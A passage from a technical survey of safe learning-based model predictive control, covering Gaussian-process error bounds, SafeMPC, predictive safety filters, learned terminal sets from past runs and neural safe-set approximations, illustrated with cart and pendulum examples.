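The error bound in these calculations has to come from data. Many methods obtain it from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, split the dynamics into two parts,

x⁺ = h(x, u) + g(x, u),

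where h is a model from physics and g is its unknown error. The Gaussian process learns g.

Its central ingredient is the kernel k(z, z′), which specifies how strongly the values of g at two state-input pairs z and z′ are related. After n noisy measurements y of the error, the prediction and its variance are

μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ y,

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ k(z).

The matrix K contains the kernel values between all pairs of data points, the vector k(z) contains those between z and each data point, I is the identity matrix, and λ² is the variance of the measurement noise.

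The widely used squared-exponential kernel equals exp(−d²/2) for two points a distance d apart, measured in units of a length scale that the engineer sets or fits. Without any data, the standard deviation σ is 1. A single measurement with a noise variance of 0.01 reduces it to 0.10 at the measured point, 0.48 at half a length scale away and 0.99 at two length scales away. Such a model would show high uncertainty about hard braking, whereas a straight-line fit extended the recorded trend.

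A safety proof needs an interval μ ± βσ that contains g at all states and inputs at once. An ordinary 95% interval makes a weaker statement, about one point at a time. Koller and colleagues use a known theorem that provides the stronger statement with probability at least 1 − δ if

β = B + 4λ √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here γ measures how much information n measurements could carry about g. B is an upper bound on the norm of g, and this norm is larger for functions that are larger or rougher than the kernel suggests. The data do not determine B, so the engineer has to know it in advance.

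### SafeMPC

The algorithm of Koller and colleagues, SafeMPC, uses these intervals in every planning step. Its plans consist of ellipsoids instead of single states. The first one is just the measured state. Each later ellipsoid has to contain every state that the real system might reach, and the algorithm constructs it as follows:

1. It moves the current ellipsoid forward with the linearised physics model and shifts its centre by the predicted error μ.
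2. It adds a margin for each state component, βσ + Cℓ²/2 + Dℓ. Here ℓ is the largest distance from the ellipsoid's centre to its edge, or slightly more if the input also varies. C limits how quickly the slope of h changes, and D limits how quickly g changes.
3. It encloses the result in a new ellipsoid, because the sum of two ellipsoids usually has a different shape.

With a fixed sequence of inputs, these ellipsoids can quickly become too large to be useful. Each step of the plan therefore includes feedback, which pulls deviations back towards the centre.

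Tightening the constraints takes no separate calculation. If the ellipsoid has centre c and shape matrix Q, all of it satisfies a limit aᵀx ≤ b exactly when

aᵀc + √(aᵀQa) ≤ b.

The square root is the margin between the ellipsoid's centre and the constraint. If the track limit is 10 metres and the cart's predicted position is uncertain by 0.3 metres, the centre may be at most 9.7 metres along the track. The last ellipsoid must lie entirely inside a terminal safe set, where a backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

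The controller stores every plan it finds. If the next planning problem has no solution, the controller applies the next step of the stored plan and adds the backup controller at the end. It repeats this until it finds a new plan or reaches the safe set. Koller and colleagues prove that a system starting in the safe set obeys all its constraints for the entire run with probability at least 1 − δ.

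Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues do not prove recursive feasibility. Their extended version, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, explains that after one step there may be no feedback law that takes the old final ellipsoid to a new one inside the safe set. This is harmless because the controller can follow the stored plan instead. The extended version also drops the requirement that the safe set be invariant, so the system may leave the set temporarily as long as the backup controller never violates a constraint. Lunardi and colleagues use a similar argument for robots with exact models.

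SafeMPC assumes that the engineer already has a terminal set and a backup controller that work on the real system. The learned model extends the region of operation outward from this initial safe set, by as many steps as a plan contains.

The simulated test shows how much the method relies on this assumption. Koller and colleagues balanced a 0.5-metre pendulum with a motor too weak to recover it from large angles. Their physics model underestimated the mass and omitted friction. They designed the backup controller, an LQR, for this wrong model, but they took the safe set from the states where that controller returns the simulated pendulum to upright. Outside a simulation, nobody would know these states exactly. The test had no other limits on angle or speed, so only the terminal constraint kept the pendulum from falling.

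The algorithm started with 25 measurements from inside the safe set and looked for the most informative new ones. In the first experiment it could restart the pendulum in any state, and it made 300 measurements for each horizon from one to five steps. With one step, it could barely leave the safe set and soon stopped learning much. Four steps worked best, but with five, the final ellipsoid was often too large to fit into the safe set, especially early on, when the model was still poor.

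In a second experiment, which ran for 200 steps without restarts, Koller and colleagues also tried adding a five-step performance plan to the safe plan. The performance plan was chosen to reach informative states and did not have to return to the safe set. The two plans shared only their first input. Using both gathered more information than using the safe plan alone, except when the safe plan's horizon was one step. The terminal constraint restricts the performance plan only through the shared input, so the short safety horizon need not limit how far ahead the controller plans for performance.

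### A faster model for large datasets

Fitting a Gaussian process exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, so ten times as many points take about a thousand times as long. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026) replaces the kernel with a fixed number of sine and cosine waves whose frequencies lie on a regular grid. The model then learns only one weight per wave, and the computation needed to add a measurement depends on the number of waves.

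The waves cannot represent every function, so the error bound needs an extra term:

|g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ |g(z) − Pg(z)| + βσ(z),

where Pg is the part of g that the chosen waves can represent. The factor β also grows slightly, because the missing part distorts the fit. For waves that imitate the squared-exponential kernel, Jagdt and colleagues derive an explicit limit on the missing part, which shrinks as they add frequencies. They found no earlier fast approximation with an error bound that holds for all states and inputs at once.

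With this bound in place of the original, SafeMPC guarantees that the system obeys its constraints for the entire run with probability at least 1 − nδ, where n is the number of state components. For a pendulum with n = 2 and δ = 0.05, this probability is at least 90%.

The simulated pendulum had the same length and mass as the earlier one but no friction. The physics model was linear and used a mass of 0.149 kilograms instead of 0.15, so most of the error to learn came from the linearisation. In 50 runs with four-step plans, the new model and a full Gaussian process explored similar regions, stayed within the limits and gathered about the same amount of information. A separate speed comparison used 100 runs with two-step plans. The new model's computing time hardly depended on the number of initial measurements, which made it faster for large datasets. Its computing time varied more between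 runs, because the number of waves depended on the fitted kernel.

The runs without restarts used a model that Jagdt and colleagues trained once and then left unchanged. These runs therefore tested safe control with a learned model, but not with one that changes during operation. The terminal safe set was again an assumption.

### Checking one step at a time

In SafeMPC, uncertainty accumulates over the plan. Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, avoid this by checking only the next step. They start with a linear model and an LQR, which provides a Lyapunov function V, and a Gaussian process learns the nonlinear remainder. At each moment the controller chooses the input closest to the LQR's that satisfies

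∇V(x)·(Ax + Bu + μ(x)) + βσ(x) ‖∇V(x)‖ + λV(x) ≤ 0.

The first term is the predicted rate of change of V, where ∇V is the gradient of V. The second is the most the model error could add to that rate. The third requires V to fall at a rate of at least λV, where λ is a positive constant chosen by the engineer. As the data reduce σ, more states meet the condition and the certified region grows.

This method does not plan multiple steps ahead, so it has no terminal constraint, but the region it certifies could serve as a terminal set. The condition must then hold everywhere in an ellipsoid, because a state that stays in its current ellipsoid as V decreases could still reach a part of it where no suitable input exists.

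Tonini and colleagues first simulated a system with two state variables and an unknown quadratic term. Over twelve rounds, the training data grew from 100 to 3,400 points, the typical prediction error fell by 97%, and the certified region grew by 28%, with no constraint violations.

In the first three rounds, the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at only 37% of the test points. From the fourth round on, they contained it at all of them. Coverage in the first three rounds may have been better in the region that the system visited, but the intervals cannot explain why no violations occurred in those rounds.

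The second simulation used three connected water tanks, whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. Without the safety condition, one level briefly dropped to 44.8% while the controller was aiming for 45.2%. With the condition, the levels stayed within the limits for about 2,000 seconds over five rounds. The prevented violation was small, so the comparison is weak evidence for the method.

The intervals in these tests also depended heavily on the kernel. For the second tank, the squared-exponential kernel's 95% intervals covered 54% of the test points, while those from a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, covered 99.9%. An exact Gaussian process was too slow, taking 66.5 seconds per query when the controller needed an answer every second. A sparse approximation took about 0.03 seconds, and its intervals covered about 94% of the test points overall but only about 83% for the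 second tank.

The guarantee also covers only steps where the controller meets the safety condition. The controller may violate this condition at a penalty, so that it always has an input to apply. The guarantee applies to each step separately, so keeping the total risk below 5% over 2,000 steps would mean allowing an average risk of only 0.0025% per step.

### Filtering another controller's input

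The same combination of plan, terminal set and backup controller can supervise a different controller, such as one that learns by trial and error. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), the other controller proposes an input, and the filter searches for a plan that obeys the constraints, ends in a terminal safe set and starts with an input as close as possible to the proposal. If a safe plan can start with the proposed input, the filter passes it on unchanged.

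If the filter finds no plan of full length, it shortens the horizon by one step and plans again, repeating this until the system reaches the terminal set and a backup controller takes over. As in SafeMPC, safety does not depend on recursive feasibility. The filter also keeps its plans in regions where the learned model's uncertainty is low enough.

To leave room for errors, the filter reduces every limit by a fraction that grows along the plan. After i steps, the fraction is

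ε(1 − qⁱ)/(1 − q),

where q is the share of a deviation that remains after one step of feedback, and the engineer chooses ε. Slow feedback makes this expensive. In their pendulum test, Wabersich and Zeilinger used ε = 0.02, a value of q of about 0.9995 and plans of 50 steps. By the last step, the formula removes 98.8% of each limit. Their terminal set allowed angles of up to 30 degrees from hanging straight down, and the formula leaves less than half a degree of that.

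The backup controller in this test switched the motor off. The terminal set was not quite invariant, because a pendulum at 30 degrees moving outward at the permitted 30 degrees per second can swing to about 31 degrees. The overshoot is harmless because the real limits were −90 and 190 degrees.

The task was to swing the pendulum upright without letting it tip over. Without the filter, the learning controller violated the limits by a wide margin. The pendulum moved cautiously when the filter had only 10 data points from around the hanging position, and swung up completely when it had 18,000 from the earlier runs. The theorem behind the filter guarantees safety with a chosen probability, here 95%, if the permitted model error is small enough. The exact threshold is hard to compute, so Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the settings by experiment, using sampled versions of the model.

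A filter that keeps a system safe can also prevent it from doing anything useful. In their extended paper, Koller and colleagues give the example of a system that moves along the whole numbers by −1, 0 or 1. It starts at 0 and may not go below 0. The state −1 has the lowest cost, so a controller that ignores the constraint proposes the input −1. The filter replaces this with the nearest safe input, 0, and the system stays at 0 forever. An input of 1 would also have been safe and would have led to the best safe state. Koller and colleagues therefore choose the first input in a single optimisation that includes both safety and cost.

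### An error radius that settles

*Bilinear Koopman-Based Robust Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (July 2026) gives a formula for a bound on the accumulated error under feedback. Its Koopman model also includes terms that multiply functions of the state by the input. After each predicted step, the method converts the function values back into a state. Otherwise the prediction could drift to function values that no state can produce, where the measured error bound would not apply.

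The planner computes a nominal trajectory as if the model were exact, and surrounds it with a tube that should contain the real state. Feedback reduces the squared distance between the real and nominal states by at least a fraction ρ per step. The distance itself therefore shrinks by a factor of √(1−ρ), while the model error adds up to L. The tube's radius δ follows

δ⁺ = √(1−ρ) · δ + L.

It stops changing when both sides are equal, at

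δ = L / (1 − √(1−ρ)).

For ρ = 0.36, the factor √(1−ρ) is 0.8. With a model error of L = 0.02, a tube that starts at radius 0 grows to 0.02, 0.036, 0.049 and 0.059 in the first four steps and approaches 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. Halving the model error to 0.01 halves this limit to 0.05. With weaker feedback, ρ = 0.19, the factor is 0.9 and the limit for L = 0.02 doubles to 0.2.

The terminal condition requires the nominal plan to end exactly at the model's equilibrium, with a tube radius no larger than the settled value. If the equilibrium is 0.08 from a constraint, a tube with a final radius of 0.1 would cross it, but one with a radius of 0.05 would not. A better model can therefore make an equilibrium near a constraint usable.

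Recursive feasibility follows because the new nominal plan can start at the state the old plan predicted, much as in the method of Knaup and Tsiotras. The controller sets the new radius to the measured distance between this predicted state and the real one. If the error bound holds, this distance is no larger than the old radius, so the remaining steps still have enough margin. The new plan ends by staying at the equilibrium for one more step.

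The simulated test used an inverted pendulum with an angle limit of 1 radian and a speed limit of 2 radians per second. The controller brought it upright from one starting state without violating either limit. The theory guaranteed only that the state would end up within 0.54 of the target, but after 150 steps it was within about 0.0000001. The bound has to allow for the largest model error anywhere in the permitted region, and the model error near the target was evidently much smaller.

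The proof assumes that the error bound covers every one-step error, but the bound was estimated from 10,000 fresh measurements and only had to cover 90% of errors, with 90% confidence. If each step had an independent 10% chance of exceeding the bound, all twelve steps of a plan would stay within it only 28% of the time. One error above the bound might not cause a violation, because the tube has some slack, but the theorem would no longer apply. The measurements were also spread evenly over the permitted states and inputs, whereas a running controller may spend most of its time in one part of that region.

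### Testing the assumptions behind the bounds

The Gaussian-process methods avoid this gap because their theorem covers all states and inputs, but they need the number B. Measurements can show that a proposed B is too small, but not that it is large enough, because g could have a narrow spike between two data points.

Jagdt and colleagues estimated B from noise-free samples of the true model error, which are available in simulation but not on a real robot. They used B = 20, so their β was at least 20. Koller and colleagues set β to 2 in their tests because the proven value can be too cautious. The two β values are not directly comparable, since B depends on the scale of the kernel. However, the theorem's guarantee does not cover the tests with β = 2.

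For some systems, no value of B is large enough. The cart's real brakes deliver at most 0.8, so the model error has a kink at that value. The squared-exponential kernel allows only perfectly smooth functions, so a function with a kink has no finite norm under it. A kernel for rougher functions can allow the kink, but its error intervals are usually wider between data points.

SafeMPC also needs the constant D, which limits how quickly the error changes. For the cart, full braking lies half a unit beyond the recorded commands, so the error in the next velocity could be as large as 0.5 D. The model fits the recorded drives perfectly, which wrongly suggests D = 0, and using that value produces the unsafe terminal set again.

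The correct value is D = 1, because beyond 0.8 each additional unit of command adds a full unit of error. With D = 1, full braking might slow the cart by only 0.5 metres per second every second. From 4 metres per second, the cart could then need 16 metres to stop, although the real cart needs only 10, so the planner would have to reject many safe states. The model's predictions for hard braking would also be of no use to the planner, since the recorded command of −0.5 already slows the cart at that rate. To shrink this margin safely, the engineer could record full braking at low speed, far from the wall.

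## Building a terminal set from states already visited safely

A robot that repeats a task can also build its terminal set from the states it visited in past runs that ended safely. The rest of the run is a known safe continuation from each of these states, so a new plan that ends at one of them can continue as the old run did.

Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, turned this idea into a method called learning model predictive control. The task must always start in the same state and end at the same resting state. The method also needs one successful run to begin with, but that run can be slow. For a race car, they suggest following the track at very low speed. The algorithm has four steps:

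1. Store every state of the successful run, together with the input applied there and the cost-to-go, which is the cost incurred from that state to the end of the run.
2. Start a new run. At each step, consider all N-step plans that obey the constraints and end exactly at a stored state. Choose the one with the lowest sum of planned cost and stored cost-to-go.
3. Apply the first input, measure the new state and plan again, until the robot reaches the target.
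4. Add the states of the new run to the store and repeat.

The stored states are the terminal set, and the cost-to-go is the terminal cost.

If the system is deterministic and the model exact, this terminal set is control-invariant, even though it consists of separate points. From each stored state, the stored input leads to the next stored state, and the robot can stay at the target. The planning problem is feasible at the start of every new run, because the first N steps of an old run are a valid plan. The standard proof then shows that the problem stays feasible until the end of the run. The input appended to each plan is the one stored for the plan's last state.

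### Why the cost does not rise from run to run

Under the same exact conditions, a new run never costs more than the previous one:

1. The cost of the old run is the cost of its first N steps plus the cost-to-go of the state it had then reached. The new run could begin with the same N steps, so its first plan costs at most as much as the old run.
2. After each step, the controller can keep its plan and extend it by one step of a stored run. This adds no cost beyond what the old plan already included. The cost paid so far plus the cost still planned therefore never rises.
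3. At the target, no planned cost remains. The total paid is at most the cost of the first plan, and so at most the cost of the old run.

The argument assumes that the starting state, the constraints and the cost stay the same and that the optimiser always finds a plan at least as good as the one it already has.

The cart with exact brakes illustrates this. It starts at rest at 0 metres and should come to rest at 7.5 metres as quickly as possible, so the cost is the number of seconds. In the first run it accelerates fully for one second, coasts at 1 metre per second for six seconds and brakes at half strength for two. This takes 9 seconds. The second run, with a horizon of two steps, goes as follows:

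| Time | State | Stored state where the plan ends | Cost-to-go from there | Total time expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m, 0 m/s | 1.5 m, 1 m/s | 7 s | 9 s |
| 1 s | 0.5 m, 1 m/s | 3.5 m, 1 m/s | 5 s | 8 s |
| 2 s | 2 m, 2 m/s | 5.5 m, 1 m/s | 3 s | 7 s |
| 3 s | 4 m, 2 m/s | 6.5 m, 1 m/s | 2 s | 7 s |
| 4 s | 5.5 m, 1 m/s | 7.25 m, 0.5 m/s | 1 s | 7 s |
| 5 s | 6.5 m, 1 m/s | 7.5 m, 0 m/s | 0 s | 7 s |

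The second run takes 7 seconds, 17% longer than the 6 seconds the cart could achieve. Every later run repeats it exactly, because any faster run would have to stay away from the stored states for more than two seconds. With a horizon of one step, the cart repeats the 9-second run forever, while with three steps it achieves 6 seconds in the second run.

The same limit applies to routes. If the first run passes an obstacle on the left, the robot can discover a shorter route on the right only if a plan can leave the old path and rejoin it within N steps.

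Rosolia and Borrelli prove that once the runs stop changing, the final run is optimal if the problem is strictly convex and every state on the path can shift slightly without losing its connection to its neighbours. This result does not apply to the cart, because its cost is a count of seconds, which is not convex. *On the Optimality and Convergence Properties of the Iterative Learning Model Predictive Controller* (2020) gives a condition that is easier to check, under which each run is strictly better than the last until the optimum is reached. For a related method, *Iterative Learning Predictive Control for Constrained Uncertain Systems* (2025) proves convergence only if the solutions stay strictly inside the constraints. It calls this assumption "quite restrictive", and the fastest run often violates it by lying exactly on a constraint.

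In simulations, most of the improvement came early. Rosolia and Borrelli first tested a system much like the cart, with a horizon of four steps and a quadratic cost. The total cost was 14.6% above the optimum in the initial run and only 0.03% above it in the next. In another test, a car driving around an obstacle needed 39 steps in the initial run, 21 in the next and 16 after four runs. A local search around the final path found no improvement, but such a search can miss a faster route elsewhere.

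Another test used a car with an unknown acceleration limit, which the controller initially estimated at a quarter of the true value. After seven runs, the controller had identified the limit and again reached the target in 16 steps. This is an easy case of learned dynamics, because the model had the right form, only one number was unknown and the measurements had no noise.

### Filling the gaps between stored states

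Optimisation is slow when the plan must end exactly at a stored state, because the controller has to choose among many separate points. The usual remedy is to also allow the plan to end at states between them.

One way to build the terminal set is to take the convex hull of the stored states, which contains all their weighted averages. Rosolia and Borrelli (2017), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, prove that this is justified if the dynamics are linear and the constraints convex. If a state is a weighted average of stored states, the controller can apply the same weighted average of their stored inputs. Because the dynamics are linear, the next state is the same weighted average of the states that followed the stored ones, so it also lies in the hull.

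For example, the cart accelerated fully when it was at 0.5 metres and moving at 1 metre per second, and braked fully when it was at 4 metres and moving at 2 metres per second. Halfway between these states, at 2.25 metres and 1.5 metres per second, the average of the two inputs is zero. The cart therefore coasts to 3.75 metres, which is halfway between the two states that followed.

The guarantee on cost also requires a convex cost function. Halfway between the target and the state one second before it, the averaged cost-to-go is half a second, but the cart still needs a full one-second step to reach the target. The hull is still safe for the cart, but the averaged cost-to-go may underestimate how long a plan takes.

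With obstacles or nonlinear dynamics, the hull can be unsafe. If past runs went around both sides of an obstacle, some averages of the stored states lie inside it. Similarly, averaging the states of a pendulum hanging at rest and one balanced upright gives a horizontal pendulum at rest, which falls if the motor is too weak to hold it. Rosolia and Borrelli acknowledge in their 2016 paper that nonlinear dynamics generally invalidate the guarantees, although the hull worked in real time on a race car.

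Another way is to accept every state within a fixed distance of a stored one, but this ignores the dynamics. If the cart once came to rest 0.1 metres from the wall, a distance of 0.5 also admits the state where the cart is at the same position but moving towards the wall at 0.5 metres per second. The cart needs 0.125 metres to stop from that state, so it would hit the wall.

### What noise and model error change

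With noise, a successful run is weaker evidence of safety, because the same input in the same state can lead to a different outcome next time. *ABC-LMPC* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines the safe set as all states the system could have reached in past runs under any possible disturbance. If the disturbances are bounded and their distribution is known, this larger set is robustly invariant. The paper proves that planning stays feasible and that the expected cost does not rise from run to run, even for nonlinear systems.

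A robustly invariant set is usually impossible to compute, so the paper's implementation collected five runs per round and accepted every state within a fixed distance of a recorded state. The paper notes that this sampled set is not robustly invariant. Five runs is a small sample. If a single random number determines the outcome of a step, a sixth outcome has a one-in-three chance of lying outside the range of the first five.

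In simulation, performance nevertheless improved from about 43 steps to about 20 for a point steering around an obstacle, and from about 38 to about 18 for an arm with seven joints, with no constraint violations. The planner knew the noise distribution, so these results provide little evidence about learned models.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also extended the region from which the controller could start. Between runs, the controller made short excursions out of the stored set and back, and new runs started from states along the successful excursions. Within 16 rounds, the starting point moved from 25 to 70 units from the target. A controller given 100 demonstrations from the original start, but no excursions, never completed the task from the distant start.

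Without noise, the stored states are safe whatever the learned model predicts, because the real robot continued safely from them. Errors in the model make it uncertain whether the robot will reach one of these states.

Suppose again that the cart's real brakes deliver only 0.8, while the model assumes 1. The first run used only half-strength braking, so its record is correct. In the second run, with a horizon of three steps, the cart reaches 2.5 metres per second at 4.25 metres. The model predicts that two seconds of full braking and one of half braking will bring it to rest exactly at the target. After one second of real braking, the cart is at 6.35 metres with a speed of 1.7 metres per second, and no plan leads back to a stored state. With full braking it would stop at 8.16 metres, short of the wall at 10 metres. It would hit a wall at 8 metres, even though it was aiming for a place where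 it had stood safely before.

With a two-step horizon, the cart drives less aggressively and finishes in 7 seconds even though the model is wrong. A longer horizon allows more improvement but depends more on the model.

The stored input led the real robot to the next stored state, but the model may predict a different one. The planner can then reject a continuation that would have worked.

### Safe sets from camera images

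*LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to robots that see their surroundings only through a camera. One network compresses each image into 32 numbers, and another predicts how these numbers change. A classifier estimates the probability that the robot has completed the task from a given state. Each plan must end where this probability exceeds a threshold, which the controller adjusts as it runs. The terminal set is a proxy in both senses, because both it and the dynamics are learned.

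A failed run can begin in safe states, so labelling all its states as unsafe would make the set too small. Wilcox and colleagues therefore also raise a state's safety score if the classifier rates the next state as likely safe, since the robot has shown that it can get from one to the other.

They compared the full method with a version that had no terminal constraint. The rates cover all training runs, averaged over ten repetitions:

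| Simulated task | Success with the set | Success without it | Violations with the set | Violations without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point around an obstacle | 99% | 82% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 87% | 74% | 10% | 25% |
| Pushing three blocks | 65% | 37% | 11% | 12% |

The learned set clearly helped the robot complete its tasks. It also reduced violations in the first two tasks, but the difference in the third is within statistical uncertainty. A 10% violation rate is far from a safety guarantee.

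Wilcox and colleagues also tested the method on a physical surgical robot, which had to guide a cable past an obstacle. The method succeeded more often and violated constraints less often than two other learning methods. The robot experiment did not include the version without the set, so it does not isolate the effect of the terminal constraint.

### States where a plan existed

A completed run is strong evidence that a state is safe. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) accept weaker evidence in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*. Their method filters the actions of a controller that learns by trial and error. Five neural networks predict the dynamics, each with an uncertainty ellipsoid around its prediction. A plan counts as feasible only if all five predictions satisfy the constraints and end in the terminal set.

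The estimated safe set is the convex hull of all visited states in which the planner found a feasible plan. Gronauer and colleagues call this an "outer approximation" of the safe set. An outer approximation contains every safe state but may also contain unsafe ones. In their safety argument, they assume that the terminal set lies inside the safe set, which an outer approximation cannot ensure. The hull may also leave out safe states that the robot never visited.

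Unsafe states can enter the terminal set in two ways. The hull fills gaps that may contain unsafe states, and a state may have had a feasible plan only because the networks were wrong. Network errors can spread. If the cart's model overestimates how well the brakes work, the planner certifies a state from which the cart cannot actually stop. Once that state is in the terminal set, later plans may end there, and the planner can certify even more dangerous states.

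Gronauer and colleagues therefore use the estimate from 5 to 20 training rounds earlier as the terminal set. The delay gives the networks time to learn from newly visited states before plans may end there. It also slows exploration, because the robot must stay close enough to the terminal set to return within one plan. However, a state certified by mistake stays in the hull despite the delay, because the hull includes every state that ever had a feasible plan.

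The experiments covered four simulated tasks, which were a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole, a two-joint arm and a drone. The networks began with 8,000 measurements from a simple, safe controller. Averaged over five repetitions, the method caused far fewer violations than most of the five other learning methods, although one did about as well on the drone. The best competitor earned higher rewards, especially on the pendulum and the arm.

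When Gronauer and colleagues added a prior physics model whose parameters were off by 20%, violations fell about tenfold without any loss of reward. The pendulum had no violations and the drone had almost none.

In pendulum tests covering 54 combinations of settings, a longer delay led on average to fewer violations but lower rewards. Every version used a terminal set, so the tests do not separate the set's effect on safety from that of the five networks and their margins.

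The share of steps in which the planner found no solution was usually at most 2%, but it rose to about 39% in the worst case on the arm. The method is also slow. Computing a five-step plan took about 0.7 seconds and a twelve-step plan about 15 seconds, whereas the simulated drone sent a new measurement every 0.02 seconds.

### A network for both the set and the cost

Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control with Neural Certificates*, return to repeated tasks with known dynamics, so only the set is a proxy. After each run, they train a network V that replaces both the stored states and their cost-to-go. The terminal set contains all states with V(x) ≤ c, for a chosen constant c, and V(x) is also the terminal cost. The training aims for four properties:

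- V is zero at the target, at most c at safe states and above c at unsafe ones.
- From every safe state, some input keeps V from rising, which makes the set control-invariant.
- From every safe state, some input also satisfies γV(x⁺) + ℓ(x, u) ≤ V(x), where x⁺ is the next state and γ, here 0.8, gives later costs less weight. This keeps V from promising a lower cost than the robot can achieve.
- Along recorded runs, the opposite inequality holds, so V does not exceed the cost that the robot actually incurred.

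The training needs examples of safe states between the recorded ones. Hashimoto and colleagues draw an alpha shape around the data, an outline that can follow inward curves that a convex hull would cut across. They treat the states inside it as safe and those outside as unsafe. This avoids some of a convex hull's errors, but a state inside the outline can still be unsafe.

If all the conditions hold, planning stays feasible and the cost never rises between runs. If the inequalities in the last two properties fail by at most δ₁ and δ₂, the cost can rise by at most

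γᴺ(δ₁ + δ₂)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.8 and the 15-step horizon of their tests, this is about 0.18 times the combined error. The feasibility proof, however, requires the invariance condition to hold exactly. Training checks the conditions at sampled points and adds any violations it finds to the training data, so violations may remain between those points.

In a simulation, a car drove around a circular obstacle. Hashimoto and colleagues compared the network with Rosolia and Borrelli's original method, starting from the same initial run:

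| Run | Cost with the network | Cost with stored states | Computing time with the network | Computing time with stored states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 5.51 | 5.51 | – | – |
| 1 | 4.09 | 4.21 | 2.7 s | 96 s |
| 2 | 3.36 | 3.76 | 2.5 s | 207 s |
| 3 | 2.99 | 3.40 | 2.6 s | 379 s |
| 4 | 2.88 | 3.02 | 1.8 s | 398 s |

The final costs differ by only about 5%, but the network made planning 36 to 220 times faster. The planning times exclude training, which happens between runs. The comparison covers only one starting state and one obstacle, so it supports the speed advantage much better than the small difference in cost.

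Hashimoto and colleagues repeated the test with a more realistic simulation of a small wheeled robot, while the controller still planned with the simple car model. The final costs were 2.97 with the network and 3.01 with stored states, so both methods tolerated this mild model error. Extending the guarantees to uncertain or unknown dynamics remains future work.

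## Training a neural network to represent the safe set

A terminal set can be built from a dynamics model instead of recorded runs. A computer can use the model to label states by whether they have a safe continuation, including states that would be too dangerous to try. A network can then learn from these labels.

The methods in this section assume the model is exact, so their sets are proxies only because a network approximates them. If the model is wrong, as with the cart's weak brakes, the labels are wrong too, and even a network that fits them perfectly would reproduce the error.

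### Labels from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assigns each state x a value V(x), which is the smallest margin to the constraints that the system will ever have under the best possible control from x. If V(x) is negative, a constraint violation is unavoidable. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set.

The calculation works backwards in time. Let c(x) be the current margin, which for the cart is the distance to the wall. Start with V = c and repeat

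V(x) ← min{ c(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

until the values stop changing. Each round takes one more future step into account. For example, the cart at 4.5 metres with a speed of 5 metres per second starts with a value of 5.5. After one round the value is 1, because even full braking takes the cart to 9 metres. After two rounds it is −2.5, and after five it settles at −7, because the cart could stop only 7 metres beyond the wall.

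Once the values have converged, every state with V(x) ≥ 0 has an input that leads to another such state, so the exact set is control-invariant. The method can also handle bounded disturbances by assuming the worst one at every step. The labels could account for a known bound on the model error in this way, but those used for the terminal sets described below do not.

The usual algorithm stores V on a grid. With 100 grid values per state variable, the cart's two variables require 10,000 points, three variables require a million, and the twelve variables of a six-joint arm require 10²⁴. Derajić puts the practical limit at about five or six variables, and even then the grid is coarse. For a mobile robot with five variables, Derajić used 50 × 50 × 7 × 7 × 7 points, so neighbouring headings were more than 50 degrees apart. A network trained on values from such a grid also learns their errors.

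Derajić also developed a way to label individual states without a grid. If the input enters the dynamics linearly and its limits form a polytope (a shape with flat sides), the best input always lies at a corner. For the cart, this means either full braking or full acceleration. A computer can therefore search through sequences of these extreme inputs. This method produced training data for systems with up to 13 state variables, although Derajić used it for safety filters instead of terminal sets. The search also introduces errors, because it covers a limited time and doesn't try every sequence.

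### Sampling the edge of the set for a robot arm

Most grid points lie far from the edge of the safe set, where they contribute little to locating it. La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete (2023), in *VBOC*, compute states that lie exactly on the edge. Their method, viability-boundary optimal control, is designed for robot arms with a motor at every joint:

1. Choose a joint configuration and a direction of joint motion at random.
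2. Find the greatest speed in that direction from which the arm can come to rest within N steps without exceeding its limits on joint angle, speed or torque.
3. Increase N and solve the problem again, until the speed stops rising.
4. Store the configuration, the direction and the speed. After collecting many samples, train a network φ to predict the speed from the other two.

The resulting state lies on the edge of the safe set because, if a slightly faster start were also safe, the solver could have improved its answer. This argument needs only a local optimum, which is much easier to find than a global one. The more common approach is to pick a complete state and use a solver to search for a stopping motion. If the solver finds none, the state counts as unsafe, even though a stopping motion may exist.

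One speed per configuration and direction is enough because every slower start is also safe. If the arm can stop from a given speed, then from half that speed it can follow the same path at half the pace. The torque needed for the motion falls to a quarter, while the torque needed to balance gravity stays the same. The total therefore lies between the original torque and the torque that holds the arm still. The motors can supply it, provided they are strong enough to hold the arm in every configuration. For the cart moving forward, the highest safe speed is √(2(10 − p)), or 4.47 metres per second at the origin.

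La Rocca and colleagues tested the method on simulated pendulums with one, two and three joints. They compared it with active learning, which concentrates its samples near the current estimate of the edge, and with a Hamilton-Jacobi method that stores V in a network. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the predicted maximum speed, in radians per second, for joints that could move at up to 10 radians per second.

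| System | State variables | VBOC | Active learning | Hamilton-Jacobi with a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Triple pendulum | 6 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 4.0 |

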